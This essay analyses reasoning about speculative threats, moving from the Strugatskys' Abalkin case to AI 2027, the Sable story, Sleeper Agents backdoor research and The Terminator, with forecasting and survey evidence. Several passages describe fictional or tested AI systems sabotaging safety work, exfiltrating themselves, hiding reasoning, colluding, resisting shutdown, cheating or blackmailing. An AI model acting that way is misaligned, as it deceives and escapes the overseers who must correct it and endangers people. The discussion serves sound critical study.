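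With this answer, Sikorski can no longer use Abalkin's behaviour as evidence. If he blames the programme for a detour and would also have blamed it for a direct trip to the museum, Abalkin's route has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Real officials have reasoned this way. In February 1942 General John DeWitt recommended removing people of Japanese descent from the West Coast of the United States. Nobody had found any sabotage, and DeWitt called this "a disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would follow.

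Sikorski's secrecy weakens the evidence further. He wanted the foundlings to know nothing, so that if the programme started they would give themselves away by rushing about without knowing what they were looking for. But an innocent man who found out part of the secret would rush about too. Abalkin says he nearly went mad when he learned he was banned from Earth. He knew only androids were forbidden to live there, so he went looking for proof that he'd had a childhood.

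Suppose a foundling with an active programme has a 90% chance of behaving strangely, and an innocent one who has discovered the ban has a 60% chance. Strange behaviour is then 1.5 times as likely if the programme is active, so it raises a 1% suspicion to about 1.5%. If officials had told the innocent foundling everything, and this had reduced his chance of behaving strangely to 10%, strange behaviour would have been a more useful warning sign, because it would have been nine times as likely if the programme was active and would have raised the suspicion to about 8%.

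Telling Abalkin about his origins might also have done harm. While Sikorski was working on another planet, psychologists told two of the foundlings where they had come from. Kornei Yashmaa took the news calmly and offered to let them examine his mind as deeply as they liked. Nilson seemed equally calm, but died 128 days later, possibly by suicide. When Abalkin tells Sikorski that he should have made him a conscious ally, Sikorski replies that Abalkin might have killed himself within a couple of months. Of these two invented cases, Yashmaa's supports Abalkin and Nilson's supports Sikorski.

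### One life against ten billion

Sikorski tells Kammerer that he would have doubts himself if he had the right to. He says scientists can prefer the simplest explanation because their mistakes are their own affair, but nobody will forgive a security service for underestimating a danger. If the house suddenly smells of sulphur, he says, the service must assume that a devil with horns is nearby and start producing holy water on an industrial scale.

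We can write his reasoning as a rule. Act if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss if it happens and C is the cost of acting. The Strugatskys don't give these numbers, but suppose that killing Abalkin costs one life, that it would certainly prevent the disaster, and that the disaster would kill ten billion people. Killing him is then worthwhile if p is greater than one in ten billion, which is slightly less than the chance of tossing 33 heads in a row.

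With a threshold this low, Kammerer's investigation can't affect the decision. If he persuaded Sikorski to lower his estimate from 10% to one in a million, the expected loss would fall from a billion lives to 10,000, which is still more than the one life lost by shooting. Even if Gorbovsky persuaded the whole commission that his beetle hypothesis was 99.9% likely to be true, shooting would still be the right choice under the rule if the remaining 0.1% meant the end of humanity.

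This result depends on the size of the loss. If Abalkin could kill only ten people, Sikorski would need a probability above 10%, and it would matter a great deal whether Abalkin had asked Glumova about the museum. So whoever decides how large the loss is has nearly decided what to do. When Kammerer asks what a single man could do to them, Sikorski says he has been racking his brains over it for forty years and come up with nothing. He applies the rule to a probability he can't estimate and a loss he can't describe, and concludes that he must kill Abalkin.

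### Whether to accept the answer

There are good reasons not to dismiss the rule just because the probability is tiny. NASA quarantined the crew of Apollo 11 for 21 days in case they had brought back germs from the Moon. Few scientists expected any, but a new disease could have been terrible, and the isolation was a small burden. One in ten billion is also larger than it sounds on a planet with ten billion people, because if each person had that chance of ending the world, we should expect about one of them to do it.

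But the Apollo quarantine was a small burden, and the astronauts came out of it alive. Kammerer notices that isolating Abalkin would have been easy and enough to stop him, so the fair comparison is between shooting him and locking him up. Suppose locking him up does no harm in itself but leaves a 1% chance that he escapes and causes the disaster anyway. Shooting him then saves more lives only if p is above one in 100 million. This is a hundred times the earlier threshold but still extremely low, so anyone who accepts that the disaster would kill ten billion people can still argue for shooting him.

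A more serious problem, which worries Sikorski himself, is that killing him might cause the disaster. Whenever Sikorski makes a decision, he suspects that it is exactly what the Wanderers expected. The Tagorans, another civilisation, once found a similar machine with 203 Tagoran larvae inside and immediately destroyed it. Sikorski thinks this may have led them into a dead end, though he admits that they think they are flourishing.

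If q is the probability that shooting Abalkin would itself cause the disaster, the expected benefit of shooting him is (p − q) × L − C. When p is two in a million and q is one in a million, shooting him saves nearly 10,000 lives on average. If we swap the two probabilities, shooting him loses just over 10,000. Nobody in the novel could tell these cases apart, yet under the rule he should be shot in the first and spared in the second.

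Yudkowsky described the general problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely the threat, he can name a number large enough to make paying look sensible. Something has gone wrong if anyone can take our money this way, though philosophers disagree about what. We could ignore probabilities below some limit, but then we might ignore a danger just because someone had divided it into many parts that each fell below the limit.

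Others would object to weighing Abalkin's life against the risk at all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined that you are at the bottom of a well and someone throws an innocent man down it, whose falling body will kill you. He asked whether you may destroy the man with a ray gun to save yourself. Many people think you may. If Abalkin had a programme, he would be in much the same position as the falling man. But you can see that the man is falling, whereas Sikorski only suspects that Abalkin is a threat, and Sikorski himself helped to create much of the evidence.

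Sikorski doesn't follow the rule consistently either. Kammerer works out that Sikorski let Abalkin leave the office in order to watch him find the disc. With ten billion lives at stake, even a one-in-a-million increase in risk means 10,000 deaths on average, which is a strange risk to take out of curiosity. The officials had also agreed never to do anything irreversible, and they refuse to send the discs into space for ever for that reason, but shooting Abalkin is irreversible too.

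The rule is a reasonable argument for watching Abalkin, and perhaps for confining him while doctors examine him, but a poor one for killing him. Whether it favors killing him depends on differences between probabilities that nobody can measure, and Sikorski hasn't tried the obvious alternative.

### Judging without the answer

Boris Strugatsky said in later interviews that there was no programme and that Abalkin was an ordinary man and a victim of circumstances, though the brothers had deliberately left the question open in the novel. Abalkin had found out by chance that he was banned from Earth and came back to check that his memories were real. He went to the museum only to see Glumova, whom he loved, and was surprised to find a disc with a mark like his own.

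Some of the novel fits this explanation. Abalkin tells Sikorski about looking for proof of his childhood, and the shooting takes place in Glumova's workshop. The connection between the discs and the foundlings' deaths is harder to explain if the foundlings are ordinary people. As with Conan Doyle's snake, an author's account of a plot may not match the text. Even if we accept Boris Strugatsky's account, it covers only Abalkin.

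The novel never reveals whether Abalkin was programmed, so readers have to judge Sikorski on roughly what he knew. People find this difficult once they know how things turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision as better when told that the patient had survived than when told that he had died, though the doctor had known the same things in both versions. An epilogue that settled the question about Abalkin would make Sikorski look like either a murderer or a hero. Without one, a reader who condemns him has to find something wrong with the decision itself.

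A reader can also change one detail at a time. Someone who approves of the shooting might ask whether they would still approve if locking Abalkin in a room were just as safe, or if only one town were in danger. Someone who condemns it might ask whether they would have let him take the disc away. Their answers show what they think about precaution, secrecy and the treatment of a possibly innocent person, so the novel is useful for the last of the four claims, the one about values.

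The Strugatskys still influence the reader's verdict through what they show. Just before his death, Abalkin sits on a bench while squirrels climb over him, and he laughs when one pokes its nose into his ear. As he lies dying, he repeats a line from a small child's rhyme about animals standing by a door. The book opens with the full rhyme, in which people shoot at the animals and they die. Readers would find it harder to pity a rude, frightening Abalkin, although he would be no more likely to have a programme.

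The novel can't show how often such suspicions are right, so we need real cases. After DeWitt's recommendation, the US government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. In the early 1980s a federal commission found no documented case of espionage or sabotage by Japanese Americans or Japanese residents of the West Coast. Other suspicions have been correct, as when the FBI arrested ten Russian agents in 2010, several of whom had lived in the United States for years under false names. But the FBI had watched them for a long time and had much better evidence than Sikorski's. Although we can't work out a general rate from these two cases, their outcomes weren't invented.

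### The Massachusetts Machine

Abalkin isn't an AI, though Sikorski calls him "the Wanderers' automaton". The novel does mention an artificial danger, the Massachusetts Machine. Kammerer recalls it while describing Isaac Bromberg, a historian of science who campaigns against all scientific secrecy and has written a book about the "Massachusetts nightmare". Kammerer says that a "new, nonhuman civilisation" of Earth emerged and began to gather strength as stunned researchers watched, and that controlling it would have taken unimaginable amounts of energy and moral effort. He doesn't explain in this passage how the machine worked or how the episode ended, so an engineer would have no mechanism to check.

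Kammerer says more about the political argument. One movement holds that people will put into practice any discovery they can, and that they should then control the consequences. He asks what happens if they fail to foresee the consequences, or foresee them and still can't control them. In such cases Earth's governing council usually orders the research to stop. The movement's extremists want more control, resources and risk, but never a ban. KOMKON-2 enforces the council's bans and prevents leaks.

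Kammerer dislikes secrets but thinks that some are necessary. When Bromberg publicised a closed line of research on human heredity, five talented young scientists nearly completed an experiment to create a new kind of superhuman. Kammerer also concedes that Bromberg is useful because he watches the people who control everyone else. The same disagreement comes up over AI. Publishing a dangerous method may help people who want to misuse it, but hiding it prevents outsiders from checking whether the danger is real.

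Sikorski's fear of a programme that stays hidden until something sets it off has a parallel in AI research. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. Someone who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong, just as years of medical examinations found nothing wrong with Abalkin. The experiment shows that a model can have a hidden trigger, but because the researchers put this one in deliberately, it doesn't show how often one arises by accident.

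The comparison fails in other respects. Abalkin is biologically human, grew up among other children and has a life to lose, whereas people disagree about whether any present AI system has experiences or interests. Engineers can also run a model thousands of times on different prompts and examine the calculations inside it. Sikorski has only one Abalkin and can't test what the disc would do to him without risking setting off the programme.

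Developers can also switch off a model they suspect, keep a copy and restart it if they were wrong. This makes C much smaller than a human life, so the case for stopping doesn't have to rely on a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction. Switching a model off can still do harm, since a hospital might depend on it or a company might lose customers to a rival. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. The officials in the novel lost their chance to decide when the eggs began to divide on their own, but an AI developer can still decide not to train or release a model.

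## AI 2027, the Sable story and whether plausibility is evidence

The Strugatskys were not trying to forecast anything, but two stories from 2025 were written to inform what people believe about AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published that April, is a scenario, a written account of one possible future offered as an aid to forecasting or planning. The second story is about an AI called Sable and fills one of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

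A reader who feels more worried after reading either story may have learned something from its arguments, but may also be responding to how naturally one event seems to lead to the next. Psychologists have found that that sense of naturalness is a poor guide to probability.

### What the two stories are for

*AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up the research that produces better ones. By March 2027 a system called Agent-3 writes software better than the best human programmer. By September its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than anyone alive, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's progress in research methods every week. Agent-4's training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check its honesty only in narrow areas, so it ends up with goals that the company never intended. Staff find signs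 that it is sabotaging their safety research. But a Chinese rival, which stole an earlier model, is only two months behind, and a committee of managers and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story has two endings. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the successor makes a secret deal with China's AI. In mid-2030, the system they create together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the second, OpenBrain questions isolated copies of Agent-4, catches them contradicting one another, and shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds models whose reasoning people can read, and by the 2030s people are settling the solar system under a world government that the United States controls.

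The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, says its goal is predictive accuracy. The group wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with mid-2025, then threw the result away and did it again. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The group had no ending in mind for the first version, much as Lem had none for *Solaris*.

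Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote to *AI 2027* that the second ending was harder to write, because this time they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. Since they chose the outcome first and then looked for a way to reach it, it is weaker evidence of what they expected. They admit that this ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* is harsher, calling only the first ending realistic and finding "wildly optimistic miracles" in the second.

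When AI 2027 was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. But their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later. Someone might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 50% for later or never. 2027 would then be the most likely year, but there would still be a 75% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of it. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to prevent confusion about this.

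In the Sable story, a company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, running overnight on a huge number of chips to work on unsolved math problems. Sable reasons in a form its makers can't read, and concludes that it would get more of what it wants if they didn't control it. It smuggles out a copy of itself, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors need its help to find treatments, so they give it more computing power and more robots, until it no longer needs people.

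Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Sable story as one way things could go, and don't expect real events to follow it. They are confident about the ending, just as a weak chess player facing Deep Blue can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2007 warning against treating fiction as evidence, as long as readers base their belief in the ending on the rest of the book.

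The AI Futures Project uses the same comparison with chess but draws a different lesson from it. The group admits that, from October 2027 onward in its scenario, it is guessing at the strategy of a player much better than itself. It continues anyway, because a story that stopped at "the AI finds a way to win" would lose much of its value.

### Why detail persuades

Narrative plausibility is how well the events of a story seem to follow from one another. Details often increase it, because they supply causes. But they can't increase the probability of the whole story. Every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens, so

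P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), after finding that people often break this rule. In their best-known experiment, they described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

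In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The typical estimates (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high answers) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The group given the longer story gave an estimate more than three times as high, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

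No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves outright. Some of the first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case the longer version gave the second group a useful idea, what Wei Dai would call an insight. But anyone who gives the invasion and the suspension together a probability of 0.47% must give the suspension at least as high a probability, since it could also happen for other reasons.

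*AI 2027* shows the same effect in its account of China's theft of Agent-2, which takes less than two hours. About 25 servers each leak roughly 4% of the model, in pieces of around 100 gigabytes, slowly enough to avoid a suspicious peak in traffic. An engineer can use these figures to check whether such a theft is feasible. But they also make the theft easier to picture, so a reader may think it more likely, even though a theft that uses 25 servers and takes under two hours is less likely than theft in general.

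The style may have a similar effect. The blogger Scott Alexander, who says in *Introducing AI 2027* that he volunteered part-time on the project, rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging. Better prose will bring the argument more readers, but it doesn't make the events more probable.

People make this error less often when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question described a sample of 100 men and asked how many were in each group, only 25% made this mistake. A reader of *AI 2027* can do the same by imagining 100 futures and counting those in which an AI kills everyone. The futures in which it does so after a 6–4 vote must be a subset of these.

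Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting forecasts from specialists, tested whether experts could protect themselves by working through several scenarios instead of one. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results. In one experiment, he asked specialists on Canada and specialists in other fields about Canada's future, including whether Quebec would leave. They judged how likely the possible outcomes were before and after working through detailed scenarios for them.

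Exactly one of the outcomes had to happen, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. After the exercise they added up to considerably more, because each outcome seemed more likely once people had imagined how it might happen. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and were usually better forecasters than the "hedgehogs" with one big idea. The foxes found it easier to imagine reasons for each outcome, and the exercise made their forecasts worse.

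Anyone who gives four such futures a 40% chance each has assigned 160% in total, and has to cut each one to 25%. *AI 2027* says that painting the whole picture can help people realise that a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought. Tetlock's experiment suggests that people will usually come to think it more likely, whether or not that is justified.

### Ten steps or twenty routes

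A story can be unlikely even when each step in it is likely. If it needs ten things to happen, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰). Even at 95% per step, the chance is only about 60%.

Each step's probability has to be estimated given the ones before it. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. He wrote that if Trump had a 50% chance at each, his chance of clearing them all would be about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds at the later ones should be higher. If his chance at each of the last three had been 80%, his overall chance would have been 6.4%. Yudkowsky calls the failure to make this adjustment the multiple-stage fallacy.

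A defender of the Sable story can also reply that the book's argument doesn't depend on Sable's particular route. Suppose there are twenty ways for an AI to kill everyone, each with a probability of 1%, and no two can happen together. The total probability is then 20%, even though each story is almost certainly false. If the routes were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

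The right calculation depends on the claim. Someone who claims that events will unfold as they do in *AI 2027* has to multiply the probabilities of the steps. If the claim is only that AI will kill everybody, by whatever means, the probabilities of all the routes to that outcome have to be added up, and an unlikely step in the Sable story makes only one of those routes unlikely. Optimists can reason the same way, because people could stay in control in many ways besides the one in the second ending of *AI 2027*.

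The twenty routes are rarely as separate as the addition assumes, because nearly all these stories need an AI that has dangerous goals and enough ability to act on them. If there is a 25% chance of such an AI, and each route would then have a 4% chance, each route comes to 1% and the total is 20%, as before. If the chance of such an AI is instead 5%, the total falls to 4%, and writing a twenty-first story won't raise it much. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree mostly about the chance of such an AI, which the list of routes doesn't address.

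People can also misuse both calculations. A sceptic can split one 80% step into two and give each 80%, which lowers the result to 64%. To keep it at 80%, two equally likely halves should get about 89% each. A pessimist can inflate the total by adding more routes, an effect Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in *Support Theory* (1994). One group of students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had natural causes at 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

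The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a second route, in which two rival companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. A story is much less likely to mislead if it comes with a probability, and members of the group have given one for a later scenario, "Plan A", in which governments agree to slow AI down. Rodriguez and Cox report, in their notes to a podcast episode, that its authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even then. Together, these estimates imply about a 4–17% chance of getting Plan A and avoiding catastrophe.

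### Whether anything could count against the book

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares use stories where they should use evidence. The three are not neutral, since they run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they mention at the start that critics expect their work to destroy the world. The book's central claim is that training an AI with today's methods will give it strange preferences that nobody intended. They found that the chapter defending this claim contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, and almost no research on real systems.

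They argue that a theory about how training works ought to predict something about the systems people are training now. If it predicts only what future machines will do, no observation can count against it until it is too late. They do not demand proof from a superintelligent machine that doesn't exist yet.

Yudkowsky and Soares do list real cases in an online appendix, such as models that cheated on programming tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests. They say they would expect this behavior if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating and blackmail are very human, and that most AIs behave well most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in the appendix that a chatbot's friendliness is not much evidence of what it wants, because developers train it over and over until it sounds friendly. Barnett and colleagues say the same reasoning would apply to a coworker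 who brings in homemade cookies, who might be generous or might be planning to poison the office.

The comparison with the coworker is weaker than it looks. Long experience shows that people who share food at work very rarely poison it, but we have no record of how machines more capable than people behave. An AI may also have been trained to seem generous, which the coworker was not.

Yudkowsky and Soares still can't count bad behaviour as evidence and ignore good behaviour. Suppose developers have a 60% chance of catching a serious case of scheming in a given year if the theory is right, and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Catching one triples the odds that the theory is right. A year without one is 40% likely if the theory is right and 80% likely if it is wrong, so it halves the odds. They can argue for different figures, and if scheming would be very hard to detect, a quiet year means little.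 But if catching a case raises the odds, a year without one must lower them at least slightly, which Sikorski failed to recognise with Abalkin.

Readers who defended the book in the comments under the essay objected to the demand for experiments. One wrote that there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce it on purpose, people dismiss the result as a toy. Another thought it was a distraction to ask whether the preferences are alien, since a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous enough. Both replies are reasonable, but the first shows only that the theory could be true despite a lack of evidence, which isn't a reason to believe it.

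The two sides also disagree about how many chances people will get. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, and that the methods then have to work the first time on one that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AIs can resist control in some situations but not others and engineers can learn from the failures. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world.

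The Sable story can't settle this, because it was written so that no weaker AI tries to escape first and fails. *AI 2027* does include a warning. OpenBrain's staff catch Agent-4, the memo reaches the newspapers, and in the first ending the committee carries on because China is close behind. This answers Barnett and colleagues better than the Sable story does, since engineers can only learn from a failure if their managers let them. But the warning leads to disaster in one ending and safety in the other, and two committee members changing their votes would have reversed the majority.

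### The curve behind the date

Unlike the Sable story, *AI 2027* has published forecasts that outsiders can check. Its forecast of when a superhuman programmer will arrive relies heavily on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to the scenario, this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AIs could do software tasks that take people years.

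A physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. Infinitely many doublings therefore take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, when the horizon becomes infinite.

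This makes the forecast depend strangely little on how good AIs are today. An AI that starts with a horizon of one hour needs ten doublings to reach about 1,000 hours, roughly half a working year, and gets there in 26 months. An AI that starts at one second, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, needs nearly 22 doublings but gets there in 36 months, only ten months later. Titotal also pointed out that a curve the team had publicised didn't come from the model it was supposed to illustrate.

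Eli Lifland, who had worked on the forecast, accepted several of the corrections but defended the curve's general shape. He argued that an AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, and that a horizon doubling at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so growth has to speed up at some point. It is also plausible that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. These are fair reasons to think the curve should bend upward, but they don't establish when the bend begins or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, and the predicted date depends on both.

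The AI Futures Project pushed its median forecast back by about a year and a half in July 2025, and later that year replaced the faulty curve. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the original timelines forecast, had expected the development of a superhuman AI programmer to take about three times as long as the other authors did.

### How the authors graded themselves

In early 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the things it could measure had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed, and most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Some of the results were:

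| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead of the top American company over the others | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

At 65% of the story's speed, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become about 32. The rapid takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would then begin around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

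They revised their forecasts again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved earlier by a similar amount. In a later re-evaluation, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the speed from 65% to between 70% and 90%.

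The authors chose the questions, judged the answers and combined the results, and each of these choices affects the grade. Seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. The mean over all 15 was 75% and the median 84%, but the authors thought this gave computing power too much weight, so they averaged by category and got 58–66%. They published this lower result as their main one, which makes deliberate bias less likely, but another grader with the same data could have reported 84%.

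AI 2027's predictions are also not always clear. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the speed of a typical run of the original AI 2027 model in which a superhuman programmer arrived in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the faulty curve on the AI 2027 website. The scenario was therefore either right about this growth or much too fast, depending on which curve counts as the prediction.

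The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research has a different problem. The AI Futures Project guessed the size of this effect in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools. The project now thinks its guess was too high, and that the effect in late 2025 was about what it had believed it to be at the start of the year. Part of the low grade therefore comes from correcting the early 2025 estimate.

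Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which other forecasters made predictions for the same year. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, but the real figure was 81%, so they were too optimistic about this test as well. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. This suggests that the scenario's mistakes were fairly ordinary, but the analysis isn't an independent check, because the AI Futures Project helped to write it.

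### What the first year says about the rest

A scenario that predicts revenue correctly can still be wrong about extinction. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part mostly extends existing trends. After that, the story depends on AI greatly accelerating AI research. AI 2027 says the events of 2027 could plausibly take anywhere from a fifth as long to five times as long, or about ten weeks to five years.

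The grades are therefore only weak evidence about the later events. Suppose results as good as those for 2025 had a 70% chance if AI 2027 is right about where AI is heading, and 60% if it is wrong, since anyone could have extended the same trends. The likelihood ratio is about 1.17, so a reader who gave the later events a 20% probability would raise that to about 23%. The results for AI's effect on research would be more informative, because the rest of the plot depends on that effect, but this is where its authors had to correct their own starting point.

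One of AI 2027's clearest wrong predictions also affects its plot. OpenBrain's managers can keep Agent-4 secret and argue about it for weeks because their American competitors are months behind. If several companies are within two months of one another, as the authors found, no single committee can decide whether to stop. That could make a reckless race more likely, or it could mean that no single AI gets far enough ahead to take over. The 65% grade covers only speed, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

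Claims about AIs' goals are even harder to grade. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that it scores revenue and test results strictly, but that nobody can score a claim that a model is "aligned" (has the goals its makers intended) until something goes badly wrong.

But one prediction leading up to the disaster can be checked before it would happen. AI 2027 predicted that by about April 2027 the leading companies would let their models reason in long lists of numbers, which people can't read, instead of in English. This is how Agent-4 hides its plans for so long. AI 2027 also says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, people would notice bad goals much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

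## The Terminator and what films do to beliefs about AI

Far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read *AI 2027*. In James Cameron's film, a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war after deciding that all humans are a threat. In 2029 it sends a robot back in time to kill Sarah Connor before she gives birth to the leader of the resistance. The 1991 sequel explains that Skynet's operators panicked when it became self-aware and tried to switch it off, so it fired missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack would kill them. The paperclip maximiser has much the same reason for getting rid of people, but the films' metal skeletons are easier to remember than Skynet's motive.

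Some people blame *The Terminator* for frightening the public with the wrong danger, and others blame it for making a real danger look ridiculous. Both claims are about viewers, so surveys and experiments can test them.

### The killer robot survey

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a treaty against them call them "killer robots", and news outlets illustrate the subject with pictures from the Terminator films. Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of scaremongering. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this accusation in an experiment they published in 2018 and described on the politics site Good Authority.

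Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and television series they had seen from a list of hits, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had science fiction in mind when they answered the questions about weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

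Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, but the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. In an earlier poll, Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign stayed the same whether or not its name included "killer robots".

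The experiment tested reminders and labels, and nobody in it watched a film. Almost every adult American has grown up around *The Terminator*, so the people who got no reminder had still been exposed to its influence. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. With two groups of 500 and opinion evenly divided, chance can easily produce a gap of six percentage points. The result for fans is even less certain, because if they made up a tenth of the sample, each group would contain only 50 of them, and chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 points. People who already distrust machines may also choose to watch more films about them.

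Other evidence suggests that the worry often comes before any influence from films. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition to autonomous weapons was strongest among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military, who have better sources of information about weapons than films. Carpenter (2013), in *beyond robopocalypticism*, noted that fiction about killer robots is quite varied. In *Terminator 2*, for instance, a reprogrammed Terminator is the hero. She suspected that people pick out the image of a robot uprising because they are already uneasy about machines that decide whom to kill.

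### False facts and absorbing stories

Psychologists can measure a story's effect on readers by randomly assigning who reads it. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio gave students stories containing some false statements about the real world, like "St Petersburg is the capital of Russia". The students later repeated some of these false statements in their answers to a general knowledge test.

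Warning students about the errors beforehand did not help, and neither did giving them stories written for 12-year-olds, which should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes. They repeated fewer errors when they had to check every sentence as they read, but Dreyer (2013) reports on the blog OnFiction that they still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed. Readers in such experiments also tend to believe they knew the false fact before reading the story.

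Viewers of *The Terminator* are more likely to absorb its assumptions than to pick up false facts. These assumptions are that a dangerous AI has a body, that the trouble starts when a computer becomes conscious, and that people would notice the attack in time to fight back. No character argues for any of this, so viewers have little reason to question it. However, Marsh and Fazio tested facts that people can look up, and assumptions about future machines may not spread in the same way. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* also notes that readers concentrate on how events fit together, which may make them less likely to remember incidental errors.

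Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied the effects of "transportation", their term for being absorbed in a story. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), they had people read a story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who became more absorbed were more likely to agree with beliefs the story suggested, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

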